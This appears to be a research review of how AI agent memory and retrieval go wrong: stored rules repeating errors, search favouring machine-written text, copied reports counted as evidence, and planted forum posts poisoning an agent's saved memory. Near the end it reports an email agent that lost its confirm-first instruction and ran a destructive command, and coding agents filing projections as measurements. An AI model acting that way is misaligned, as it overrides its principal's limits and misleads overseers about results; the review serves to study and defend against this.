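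GPT-5.5 gained one puzzle and then lost six, and choosing each model's best point afterwards exaggerates its fall. Even so, all four models declined, and two ended up doing worse than they would have with no memory. Claude Sonnet 5 still came out ahead.

Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) lowered scores by less than four points, so the length of the context does not explain these results. Better instructions helped somewhat. An automatic search for a better prompt raised GPT-5.4's success with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt included an instruction to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint."

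### How a deleted rule can return

In the tests with correct solutions, the model's mistakes could not contaminate the records it learned from. At work they can, because agents draw lessons from their own runs, and earlier lessons have shaped those runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* sets out the path that makes error reproduction possible:

$$\text{old rule} \;\rightarrow\; \text{action} \;\rightarrow\; \text{record of the action} \;\rightarrow\; \text{new rule}.$$

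One rule in IBM's system told agents to keep requesting pages of a list until a page came back with fewer items than the page limit. An agent assumed the limit was 20, but the service sent 5 items per page by default, so the agent took the first page for the last and stopped. The record of that run shows a request, five items and an agent that considered the job done. A model drawing lessons from that record might write a new rule that this list fits on one page, which would repeat the mistake without mentioning the original rule.

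Deleting the old rule leaves this descendant in place, along with the records from which a model could derive the rule again. To remove descendants as well, the system has to record which rules were in the context during each run. Let $q$ be the probability that a new lesson draws on a run exposed to a bad rule, $\alpha$ the probability that the lesson is then bad too, and $\eta$ the probability that the system stores the bad lesson. One round of lesson-writing produces and stores such a descendant with probability $q\alpha\eta$. Excluding exposed runs reduces $q$ to zero, and rejecting every bad lesson reduces $\eta$ to zero, but someone first has to identify those runs or lessons.

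How often this happens is unknown. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if runs that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than runs that did not. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other rules, by as much as 55 percentage points. This is only an association. Agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make those rules and any lessons drawn from the same tasks look harmful. The study doesn't report how many rules were in each group, and it didn't trace any particular error through the cycle.

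Its remedy has better support. The agent stores records of its runs and their outcomes, but no rules. For each new task, it retrieves similar runs and either uses them directly or has a model write guidance from them, depending on what worked for similar tasks before. It discards the guidance when the task ends. Across three models and three simulated environments, its success rate averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for agents that always used the records directly, 49.0% for agents with stored rules and 49.3% for agents with both.

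That design differs from the others in several ways, so a narrower test is more informative. The researchers let the agents write guidance as before but stored it for later tasks. On household tasks, the success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama-4-Scout and from 96.0% to 92.7% for the much more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next. On shopping tasks, it fell by 12.3 and 6.7 percentage points, respectively. When guidance isn't stored, bad guidance can still do lasting harm by shaping a run that goes into the records, but no later agent reads the guidance itself.

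Vetting the rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules, agents that relied on stored rules raised their success rate on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to the discard-after-use design lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Apparently, a rule can pass careful review and still be worse than guidance written for the task at hand.

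### Summarizing without losing the source

Some summarizing is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues concede that raw histories are not a long-term answer, because they grow without bound and are hard to combine into anything general. Compaction is also unavoidable within a single long task, so the quality of the summary matters a great deal. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the best summarizer raised an agent's success at fixing software bugs from 49.0% to 55.5%.

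A disk can hold much more than a model's context, so a summary can shorten what an agent reads without replacing the original records. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system built on this principle. A model draws at most three lessons from each run and never rewrites them. Each lesson links to an account of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the full log. The agent starts with all the lessons and has instructions to open the log when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. A company that keeps the logs could also rebuild its lessons from them.

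Across eight sets of tasks, agents using WikiTrace averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for agents that had the same lessons without the logs and 79.5 for agents with no memory. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, Lee and colleagues found failure rates of 4.5% with WikiTrace, 6.5% with the lessons alone, and 9.7% when the agent ran again without memory. Even the lessons alone therefore prevented more of these failures than they caused. In the simulated text environments, agents opened the logs in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, which suggests that they did not need to reread everything to benefit.

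The IBM system merges lessons only when following one would mean following the other. It groups lessons with similar embeddings, asks a model to merge within each group, and records how many original lessons went into each result. Those counts must add up to the original total, and any lesson the model overlooks is kept unchanged. For the model DeepSeek-V3.2, this turned 290 lessons into 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from a single lesson each.

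Jayaram and colleagues first asked for a small set of highly relevant guidelines and received twelve that read well but added only 2.9 percentage points to the agent's completion rate on AppWorld tasks. With all 191 guidelines, the agent completed 89.3% of the tasks, 9.5 points more than without memory. Most of the value lay in lessons that a summarizer would drop because each had come up only once. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with about 29 selected guidelines than with all 199 of its own, so agents still need a way to select from a complete set.

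Merging also accidentally destroyed information. An early version of the IBM software rebuilt each merged guideline from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the counts. Even a high count doesn't guarantee that a guideline is correct. The faulty rule about pages had one of the higher counts because many runs had led to it. Jayaram and colleagues corrected the rule by hand, and they write that they would not run an unattended memory loop without some signal of whether a guideline is correct or current. They and Lee and colleagues each built the memory once and then froze it, so neither test shows how well these methods work after hundreds of updates.

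Strict checks on merging also limit how much a store shrinks. *MEMOIR* (2026) allows a merge only if a test shows that the evidence in the original records survives. An audit of 100 accepted merges found no losses, but the store shrank by only 1.42%. A company that merges this carefully will keep almost as many records as before, and its agents will depend on search to find the right ones.

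## Why search can favor machine-written documents

Search systems score documents against a query and return the top few. Besides the embedding search described earlier, many use BM25, a standard keyword method that gives a document points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query alongside each of the top documents and reorders them.

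A document shapes an answer only if search returns it and the answering model relies on it. Machine-written text can have an advantage at either step. Search may rank it above human-written text with the same content, which researchers call source bias. A model may also rely more on text it wrote itself, which they call self-preference. Retraining the search model could reduce source bias, but it would not change how the answering model uses documents already in its context.

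### From training data to search results

Concern about AI systems consuming their own output began with training. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the best-known result, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). When developers train each generation of a model on the previous generation's text, rare cases disappear first, and then the output narrows. Researchers call this model collapse, and random sampling is enough to start it. If one complaint in ten concerns a wrong invoice, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing none, and a model trained only on that sample would not learn that such complaints exist.

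Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the damage stays limited when developers add machine-written data to the original data instead of replacing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports the same result from several studies. How much original data a model needs is less clear. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome, whereas *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

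The finding about added data may not carry over to search, even though companies often keep the original records when agents add notes. A training run draws on the whole collection, while a search passes perhaps ten documents to the model. An original can therefore stay in the files for years without entering a model's context again.

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this with fixed models. They started with a collection of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four public question sets. In each of ten rounds, five models answered the questions and the researchers added the answers to the collection. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 search results. This is partly because of how many answers the researchers added. If every round added five answers per question, as the first did, each question ended up with 50 machine-written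 documents, enough to fill the top 50 results.

The first round is better evidence of a ranking advantage. The five new documents per question already filled 81% to 86% of the top five places with one embedding model, but only 20% to 58% with BM25. The models had written these documents to answer the same questions, so some of the advantage probably came from their relevance.

### Two versions of the same passage

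To isolate source bias, researchers pair a human-written passage with a machine's rewrite of it and check which one ranks higher. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 embedding models and 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The five models trained on queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant all favored the machine rewrites on every dataset. Results were mixed for general-purpose embedding models and for models trained without such labels. When the researchers trained three of the models in this last group on MS MARCO, a large set of labeled web searches, all three shifted toward machine-written text.

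Huang and colleagues suggest that search models learn a shortcut from relevance labels. Passages marked as relevant tend to have more predictable wording and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of a collection, and so do machine rewrites. A search model that favors these traits will rank the rewrites higher. However, the measured correlations between unpredictability and search score are very weak, at only −0.02 to −0.03. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also doubt that predictability explains much, because in their test it agreed with relevance only about as often as chance.

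Both studies nevertheless trace the bias to training. Xion and Nejdl found that the embedding model Contriever favored human-written text before training on MS MARCO and machine-written text afterwards. Training on machine-written documents produced a strong preference for them, so a company that tunes its search on agent-written files could create the bias itself.

### How steady accuracy can hide dependence

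In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the search company NAVER, measured how far machine-written text can take over search results. They used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions from the MS MARCO dataset. GPT-5-nano, a small model, then wrote 20 articles per question, each combining a random selection of those pages. The researchers added the articles to the pool one at a time and compared BM25, which ranks pages by keyword matches, with a ranker built on GPT-5-nano.

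| Machine-written share of pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, model ranker | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

This experiment is not a clean test of source bias, because the prompt told GPT-5-nano to act as a search-optimization specialist and use rare keywords from the original pages, which BM25 rewards. The articles were also better sources, since a stronger model judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the web pages. The experiment does show that nearly all the evidence behind a system's answers can change without any visible effect on accuracy.

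Accuracy held because the articles were based on the original pages. Suppose an agent at the wholesaler writes five briefings from one supplier contract, and search starts returning the briefings instead of the contract. Agents still answer questions about delivery terms correctly, and a monthly accuracy check shows no problem. When the supplier amends the contract, all five briefings become outdated at once. They still agree with each other, and an agent may count them as five sources. To detect this dependence on the original in advance, someone would have to change or remove an original and ask the questions again.

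In *Spiral of Silence*, the number of errors hardly changed over the rounds, but the errors became entrenched. In early rounds, many of the questions that the models got wrong still had a document with the right answer among the top five search results. By the tenth round, almost none did, so a better model reading the same results would have had little to correct the errors with. Fewer than 1% of questions were still switching between right and wrong from one round to the next.

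Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberately altered facts. When these made up 67% of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places under BM25 and almost none under the model ranker. The answering model rarely cited them. An agent's unintentional mistake, drawn from real company records, may be harder to screen out than articles written without any of the original sources.

### When a model reads its own answers

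In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied what happens when a model's answers become its sources. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model retrieves documents before answering. They used 1,019 questions with no single right answer, such as who the best streamers on Twitch are, and started with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, a model answered each question ten times. It was then told to expand one or more of the answers into online articles without changing the answer. These articles became possible sources for the next round.

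The study had three simulations. In Replace All, new articles replaced every source in each round. In Replace One, one new article replaced one original in each round. In Search, the simulation most like a company's memory store, each new article joined a pool that kept all the originals, and the system retrieved the ten best-matching passages.

Druck and Smith counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items, and an advice question as collapsed when a model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. Of 1,528 runs, 79.6% ended in collapse. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 list questions and 57 advice questions.

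| Simulation | Lists collapsed, first round | Lists collapsed, end | Advice collapsed, first round | Advice collapsed, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |

Keeping the originals in the pool therefore reduced collapse only modestly. As a control, Druck and Smith ran the process without adding articles and saw only the variation they expected from random sampling, but they give no figures. In Replace One, 22.8% of the list questions had collapsed after a single article. Even popular items could disappear. *Half-Life* appeared in every first-round answer about the best video games and in none by round ten of Replace All. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different sets of streamers, so the answers were not converging on the best-supported list.

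The researchers have a commercial interest in this subject. According to the web software company Prerender, Smith is chief executive of the marketing agency Graphite, and Druck is its chief AI officer. Graphite sells search-optimization services and helps brands earn citations in AI answers, so a finding that one article can reshape a model's answers suits its business. The paper names their employer but includes no statement of interests. Its raw data are public, so others can check the results.

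To test whether models prefer their own writing, Druck and Smith looked at the second round of Replace One, where the model's own article appeared alongside original pages. Models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other pages classified as AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written pages. Because the models' articles might have been better, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score every source. Among 193 sources with top marks for relevance, organization and directness, models cited their own articles 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3%.

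Even when scores were equal, each article differed in an important way because it expanded an answer that the model had just given to the same question, from mostly the same sources. The model was likely to give a similar answer again and then cite the source that agreed with it. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this agreement from a preference for the model's own style.

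Other evidence suggests that models share a preference for machine-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Across the three kinds of description, models chose their own text an average of 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so there was no detectable extra preference for their own.

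The same calculation gave 14.8 points for an older experiment by Tan and colleagues. In that experiment, each model had written its passage from what it had learned in training, so the passage also matched the answer the model would already have given. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The five models in the main analysis all date from 2024 or earlier.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. When the models answered questions from a human-written passage and a machine paraphrase, neither consistently favored its own paraphrases. But GPT-3.5 chose passages written specifically to answer the question 75% to 86% of the time. Both models usually chose a true human-written passage over a false one of their own, although they favored their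 own more when both passages were false.

The right remedy depends on the cause. A company could have one model write its records and another read them, which would help if models favored their own style. It would offer little protection if models favor answers they already agree with and the second model reasons in the same way as the first. An agent's saved answer to a recurring question both fits the question closely and states what the model would probably say anyway.

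### Write-back with known answers

Saving machine-written text can also make search more useful. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, start with questions that have known answers. For question $i$, let $s_i^{\text{nr}}$ be the model's score without retrieval and $s_i^{\text{rag}}$ its score with retrieved documents. The system goes further only if

$$s_i^{\text{rag}} - s_i^{\text{nr}} > 0.01 \quad\text{and}\quad s_i^{\text{rag}} > 0.1.$$

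It then tests each retrieved document alone and keeps those that improve the answer. If none does, it keeps the top two. A model condenses the selected documents into a short encyclopedic note without seeing the correct answer. The notes go into a separate index, and later searches cover both the notes and the unchanged originals.

Results improved in all 48 combinations of two models, four retrieval methods and six datasets, by an average of 2.14 percentage points. The labeled examples supplied information from outside the loop by showing which documents had helped produce a correct answer. On four of the datasets, at most 14% of the questions passed the first test, which an agent that saves every plausible answer does not apply.

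The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the labels, because the main comparisons include no version without them. Combining scattered facts into one short note might help by itself. On one dataset, the notes improved results even though in 96% of cases no single document passed the second test. The system wrote its notes only once, from original documents, so the study didn't test whether the benefit would survive repeated rounds. Lu and colleagues warn that invented details could enter the notes and persist. To copy the method, a company would need its own verified answers, such as support tickets whose fixes an engineer had confirmed.

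### What carries over to a company's files

These loop experiments all used public text rather than a real company's files, so for now any conclusion about companies is an inference. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) could serve as a test bed, with about 500,000 synthetic documents from nine kinds of workplace source, including near-duplicates and conflicting information.

Some pressures on the open web are weaker inside a company, where agents don't usually stuff notes with keywords to attract readers. But a narrow question may have only three or four relevant documents, so one agent-written summary can make up a large share of what search finds. People also ask the same questions repeatedly, so a saved answer matches the next request almost perfectly.

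Filters in company search could make the problem worse. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes systems that favor recent documents and return only those the user is allowed to see. If an agent restates a two-year-old fact today, a recency filter may treat the restatement as newer evidence than the original. If a contract is restricted but a summary of it is in an open channel, most employees' agents will find only the summary.

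A company has an advantage over a web search engine because it can record who or what wrote each document. On the web, software has to infer authorship. Druck and Smith's detector classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as at least partly AI-generated, but such detectors make mistakes. With recorded authorship, a company could reserve places in its search results for original records. *W-RAG* (2026) tests a related idea for drafting business documents, in which each internal source has a set weight. The finished drafts largely reflected those weights.

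How much this matters depends on whether a company loses variety or truth. Druck and Smith excluded factual questions, so their 79.6% measures lost variety and does not measure how often the answers were wrong. A company wants near-identical answers about its refund policy, but in a shortlist of suppliers they can mean that a good candidate is missing because one early answer left it out. Truth is lost when a correct record no longer reaches the agents that need it, as in *Spiral of Silence*. Asking an agent the same question ten times can reveal lost variety, but ten identical answers could mean either that the evidence is clear or that searches no longer return the contrary evidence.

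## Shared records and repetition mistaken for evidence

How much an agent should believe matching records in a shared store depends on where they came from. If ten of the wholesaler's agents each chased a different unpaid invoice and each wrote "credit risk," the customer probably is a credit risk. If nine of them instead repeated the first agent's note, the ten records contain only one agent's evidence.

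### Independent and copied reports

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference is. The odds of a claim after a report equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one customer in ten is a credit risk, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that agents write "credit risk" three times as often about customers who are one as about customers who aren't. Then one report, ten independent reports, and one report with nine copies give

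$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3=\frac{1}{3}, \qquad \frac{1}{9}\times 3^{10}=6561, \qquad \frac{1}{9}\times 3\times 1^{9}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

These odds correspond to probabilities of 25%, 99.98% and 25%. Each copy multiplies the odds by 1 because an agent that repeats the first note will write "credit risk" whether or not the customer is one.

Many cases fall in between, such as ten agents that read the same contract and make partly different mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for normally distributed errors of equal size. If the errors of $k$ reports have correlation $\rho$, the reports are worth

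$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten reports are worth 2.7, and no number of reports can be worth more than 3.3. The correlation can be much higher for a language model. When Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a model read the same synthetic documents repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of about 0.72. A calculation that wrongly treated the reports as independent gave a range containing the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32.

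Agents with separate evidence can also make the same mistakes if they run on similar models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Bara proves that identical reports can come either from copying or from separate observations, and that the two histories can justify different conclusions. When those conclusions differ, even a careful reading of the text alone will be wrong in at least one case, because it must give the same answer in both.

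### What models make of copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false claims about invented people, presented as news reports. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose only from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. Gemini accepted none of the claims when told in a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note made no clear difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4.

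Those models are now old, and the best current ones can do the arithmetic. Shao and colleagues told models which reports shared a source, how reliable each report was and how strongly the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three fully dependent reports as worth about 2.9 independent ones.

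A company's files rarely come with that information, and a blanket instruction to count each source once can make predictions worse. When the reports from one source had independent errors, the instruction increased the prediction error of Opus and Sol by about a third, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) changed only how records were grouped, and found that wrongly splitting one source's records into several groups shifted results by 10 to 33 percentage points.

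### Deciding what enters a shared memory

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for keeping false claims out of shared memory. Its Correlated Promotion Benchmark runs a team of six agents for six rounds. In each round, the agents read the shared memory and any documents assigned to them, then propose one-sentence claims with their sources. An admission rule decides which claims enter the memory, where every agent can read them from the next round on. The system logs every read and write. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only the shared memory.

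In one scenario, an agent receives a web text naming Petra Kyle as the new head of a county board, and another agent receives a web text naming Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official register document confirming that Kyle is the head. All the facts are invented, so the models can't know them from training, and the researchers know which texts are copies. The researchers ran 100 such set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and the much more capable Claude Opus 5.

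The table gives the range across the four models. Right answers count only set-ups that contained a true answer.

| Admission rule | What it admits | False answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Share all | Everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | Claims with a supporting source and no visible contradiction | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | Whatever the model approves | 19–45% | 40–78% |
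| Source type | Recent, uncontradicted claims from a source labeled authoritative | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Independence vote | Claims with two sources that don't look like copies | 11–18% | 17% |
| DEPEN | Claims left with enough support after discounting suspected copiers | 11–18% | 15–17% |
| Review all correlated | Claims whose support doesn't look correlated; the rest go to review | 11–18% | 13–17% |

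The review rule comes from *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), which warns that five agents repeating a claim may all be echoing "one copied stale note."

The source-type rule did best by a wide margin. The other rules that still answered gave 22% to 47% false answers, according to the paper's abstract, but that range omits Claude Opus 5 judging its own team's claims, which gave 19% false answers and only 40% right ones. The benchmark also suits the source-type rule, because the reader was right about 90% of the time when the scenario included an official document and never right when it didn't.

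When a model decided whether to approve claims, the results depended heavily on which model was used. Qwen approved every claim its agents proposed in the basic scenarios. A-MemGuard, a published check that compares a new claim with its sources and with existing memories, rejected 18% of false claims with Llama and almost none with the other models. The false claims came with source texts that supported them, so there was little inconsistency to find. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports a similar failure among agents that shared one feed. They accepted a rumor more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed it.

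### Why removing duplicates didn't help

When the memory held one false belief and no true one, that single record was enough for the reader to repeat the false belief in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The reader was told to use the shared beliefs "and nothing else," so this figure is weak evidence of how often a model would repeat a false belief when it can check elsewhere.

Merging duplicate records does little to remove false beliefs, because one copy of the error remains. Li and colleagues replaced their store with Mem0, a memory package that merges new records into existing ones. With Llama, Mem0 merged 86% of the admitted claims, mostly by combining false claims with false beliefs already in the store. At the end, 60% of the set-ups still held a false belief, compared with 63% with the ordinary store. With the other three models, the share didn't change.

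A competing true record helped much more. When memory held one false and one true belief, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and named both in another 29%. All these cases came from scenarios like the one about the county board, where official confirmation arrived later, so the protection may be weaker in other settings.

### How copies and labels get past the rules

The rules against copies require more than one source, so they also reject true claims that have only one. In the 60 basic scenarios, they admitted no claims, true or false, probably in part because they counted only the sources an agent cited for its own claim. If two agents each held separate evidence for the same fact, neither agent's claim had two sources.

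Over all 100 set-ups, the independence vote admitted 5% to 13% of true claims and 12% to 31% of false ones. Much of this gap comes from the mix of tests, because reworded copies of false claims appeared in twice as many set-ups as true claims with independent support. The next table gives a fairer comparison by using true and false claims in matching forms. It shows how often each rule admitted the claim when an agent held two sources for it. Each figure is based on 20 to 40 runs.

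| Rule | Exact copy: false | Exact copy: true | Reworded copy: false | Reworded copy: true | Independent source: false | Independent source: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence vote | 0% | 0% | 72% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Model as judge | 55% | 50% | 57% | 55% | 80% | 93% |
| Source type | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Perfect knowledge of copying | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 90% |

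The result of the independence vote depended far more on how the second source was written than on whether the claim was true. The vote caught exact copies but let most reworded ones through, and agents reword things constantly. Metales and colleagues had three models rewrite 200 news articles each, and a standard text-matching tool linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Bara found that rewording reports strongly affected how many separate sources a similarity-based method counted, while quadrupling the number of real sources barely changed the count.

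The source-type rule blocked the reworded copies only because they were labeled "web text." When Li and colleagues labeled the same kind of false copy as a register document, the reader's rate of false answers rose from 0% to 70%. The rule relies on the label and cannot check whether it is accurate. In a company, the label might be a folder called "approved policies" or the name of a manager who never made the decision.

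The last row of the table shows a version of the independence vote that was given exact information about which texts were copies, which no real rule could have. It rejected every copy, whatever the wording or label, but still admitted 95% of false claims that had an independent second source. Tracking where records come from can show how many independent sources a claim has, but those sources can all be wrong.

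### How much the loop adds to the original error

Li and colleagues also ran a version of the 60 basic scenarios in which agents could add claims to the shared memory but couldn't read what others had added, which breaks the feedback loop. Every claim was admitted in both versions.

| | Claude Opus 5, reading on | Claude Opus 5, reading off | Qwen3.5-9B, reading on | Qwen3.5-9B, reading off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
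| Claims proposed per scenario | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False beliefs written in total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| False answers by the reader | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

With Claude Opus 5, removing the loop eliminated about three quarters of what the agents proposed but only one false belief. Nearly all the false beliefs came from the documents the agents had received. In this test, the loop added a lot of agreement but very little error. A company with the same problem would gain more from checking what enters its files than from stopping agents from reading each other's notes.

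However, the test was poorly suited to detecting harm from repetition. Every claim was accepted, so a false claim didn't need extra support, and Li and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the added agreement would help false claims pass rules that count support. The runs lasted only six rounds, and none of the rules ever withdrew a belief, so the test couldn't show whether repetition makes an error harder to correct.

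*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly, using 190 questions and four memory systems. The test had three versions. In the first, the system stored an outdated or irrelevant answer once. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times without writing anything. In the third, it saved a new record derived from the answer after each retrieval. The system then received the same verified correction in all three versions.

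Retrieval alone barely changed the old answer's share of the search results. Writing answers back raised it sharply in all four systems, and copies of the old answer displaced the correction. After the writing stopped, the old answer's share stayed nearly flat over 30 further searches. The researchers allowed only one record per original source into the context, blocked records that the correction had replaced, and made the answer follow verified evidence. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6.

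The experimenters forced the write-backs, so the study doesn't show how often agents would make such copies on their own. Still, the two studies together suggest that the loop mainly entrenches falsehoods that already exist. It may create few new ones, but it can copy an existing one so many times that a later correction doesn't reach the model.

### Projections filed as measurements

Agents can also add false claims to a shared record when their sources are accurate. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes wikis that researchers maintain with their coding agents. It reports that agents repeatedly file projections and comparisons between unlike datasets as if they were measurements. Later readers can't tell these figures from measured ones.

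Their best-documented case comes from a two-person project on software that reads manufacturers' websites and answers 20 set questions about each company. According to the wiki, the software had answered all 20 questions for one manufacturer and then all 20 for another. Both results came from the same faulty counter, which treated any reply as an answer, including "not visible on this page." The second result therefore looked like a replication but couldn't confirm the first.

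One of the researchers became suspicious when an answer in a later experiment cited the model's "prior knowledge" as its source. The project had kept every reply from the earlier experiments, so the researcher could recount them. Only 14 answers in one experiment and 12 in the other rested on evidence from the websites. After the team fixed the counter and reran both experiments, the software answered 18 questions for each manufacturer. The inflated count had also made the software stop exploring too early. After the fix, it extracted 54 concepts from one site, up from 16.

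The wiki's rules now require real script output behind every number, a label saying which data it covers, and an honest record of failures. The team also keeps the original claims of 20 out of 20 beside the corrections so that future readers can learn from the mistake. This works for a person who reads the whole page, but an agent whose search returns only the old entry could take it as current, as happened with outdated facts in Murshed's tests. This account covers one small project and comes from the people who built the wiki template.

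### Claims that outlive their source

A reader can discount a rumor only if the record still shows that it was one. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how that information gets lost in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. A function called heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals to check email, news or social media. It runs in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads in the background enters the same context. If the user later asks the agent to save what it has learned, the agent can store a stranger's claim in long-term memory without its source and present it as fact days later.

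The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and planted nine false posts. Some recommended software versions with known security holes, some promoted the riskier of two fictional financial services, and some cited papers that don't exist. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts in the background. The researchers then gave each agent some unrelated tasks, asked it to save, and questioned it on the subject in a fresh session.

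| Request to save | False claim saved | Misled in new session | Misled with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 22% |
| Explicit request to review the session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 42% |

The posts contained no hidden commands, and the requests did not mention the false claims. A more realistic version had one false post among 20. With the strongest request, agents saved the claim in 29% of runs and were misled in 18%.

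Apparent agreement was the most persuasive cue. In tests within a single session, agents were more easily misled by a post whose comments all endorsed it than by a moderator's post that drew doubtful comments. Repetition therefore made agents more likely to accept a claim, and the saved note could then omit any sign that the support came from a comment thread. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the sleeper effect, in which people can remain influenced by a claim from an unreliable source after forgetting where they heard it.

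The experiments used one small model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, which later received a partial fix. They also didn't test whether including a claim's source in the notes made a difference. The results show that background claims can survive into later sessions, but not how many misled agents would have rejected a claim labeled "from a forum post."

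## How permissions and decisions change when agents record them

Agents record what their principals have allowed, forbidden and decided, as well as facts about customers or county boards. If an agent at the wholesaler finds "orders from this supplier need no approval" in its memory, it will order without asking. If no manager ever said so, the agent breaks its principal's rules by following its own records. Memory therefore helps govern what an agent does, along with its instructions and the access rights built into its tools. A permission in memory is called false authority if no principal's instruction supports it.

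Ding and colleagues warn that when an agent's permissions persist between tasks, a permission granted for one purpose can broaden to cover another, or remain in force after consent has ended. An agent that starts every task afresh avoids this because its permissions reset too. Only 72 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed deal with authority.

### The email agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent work on her email and told it to confirm before acting. The setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026). Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, which condenses the agent's context into a summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. Willison (2026) describes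 screenshots in which Yue asks the agent what it is doing while it runs a command labeled "Nuclear option." She had to run to the computer to stop it.

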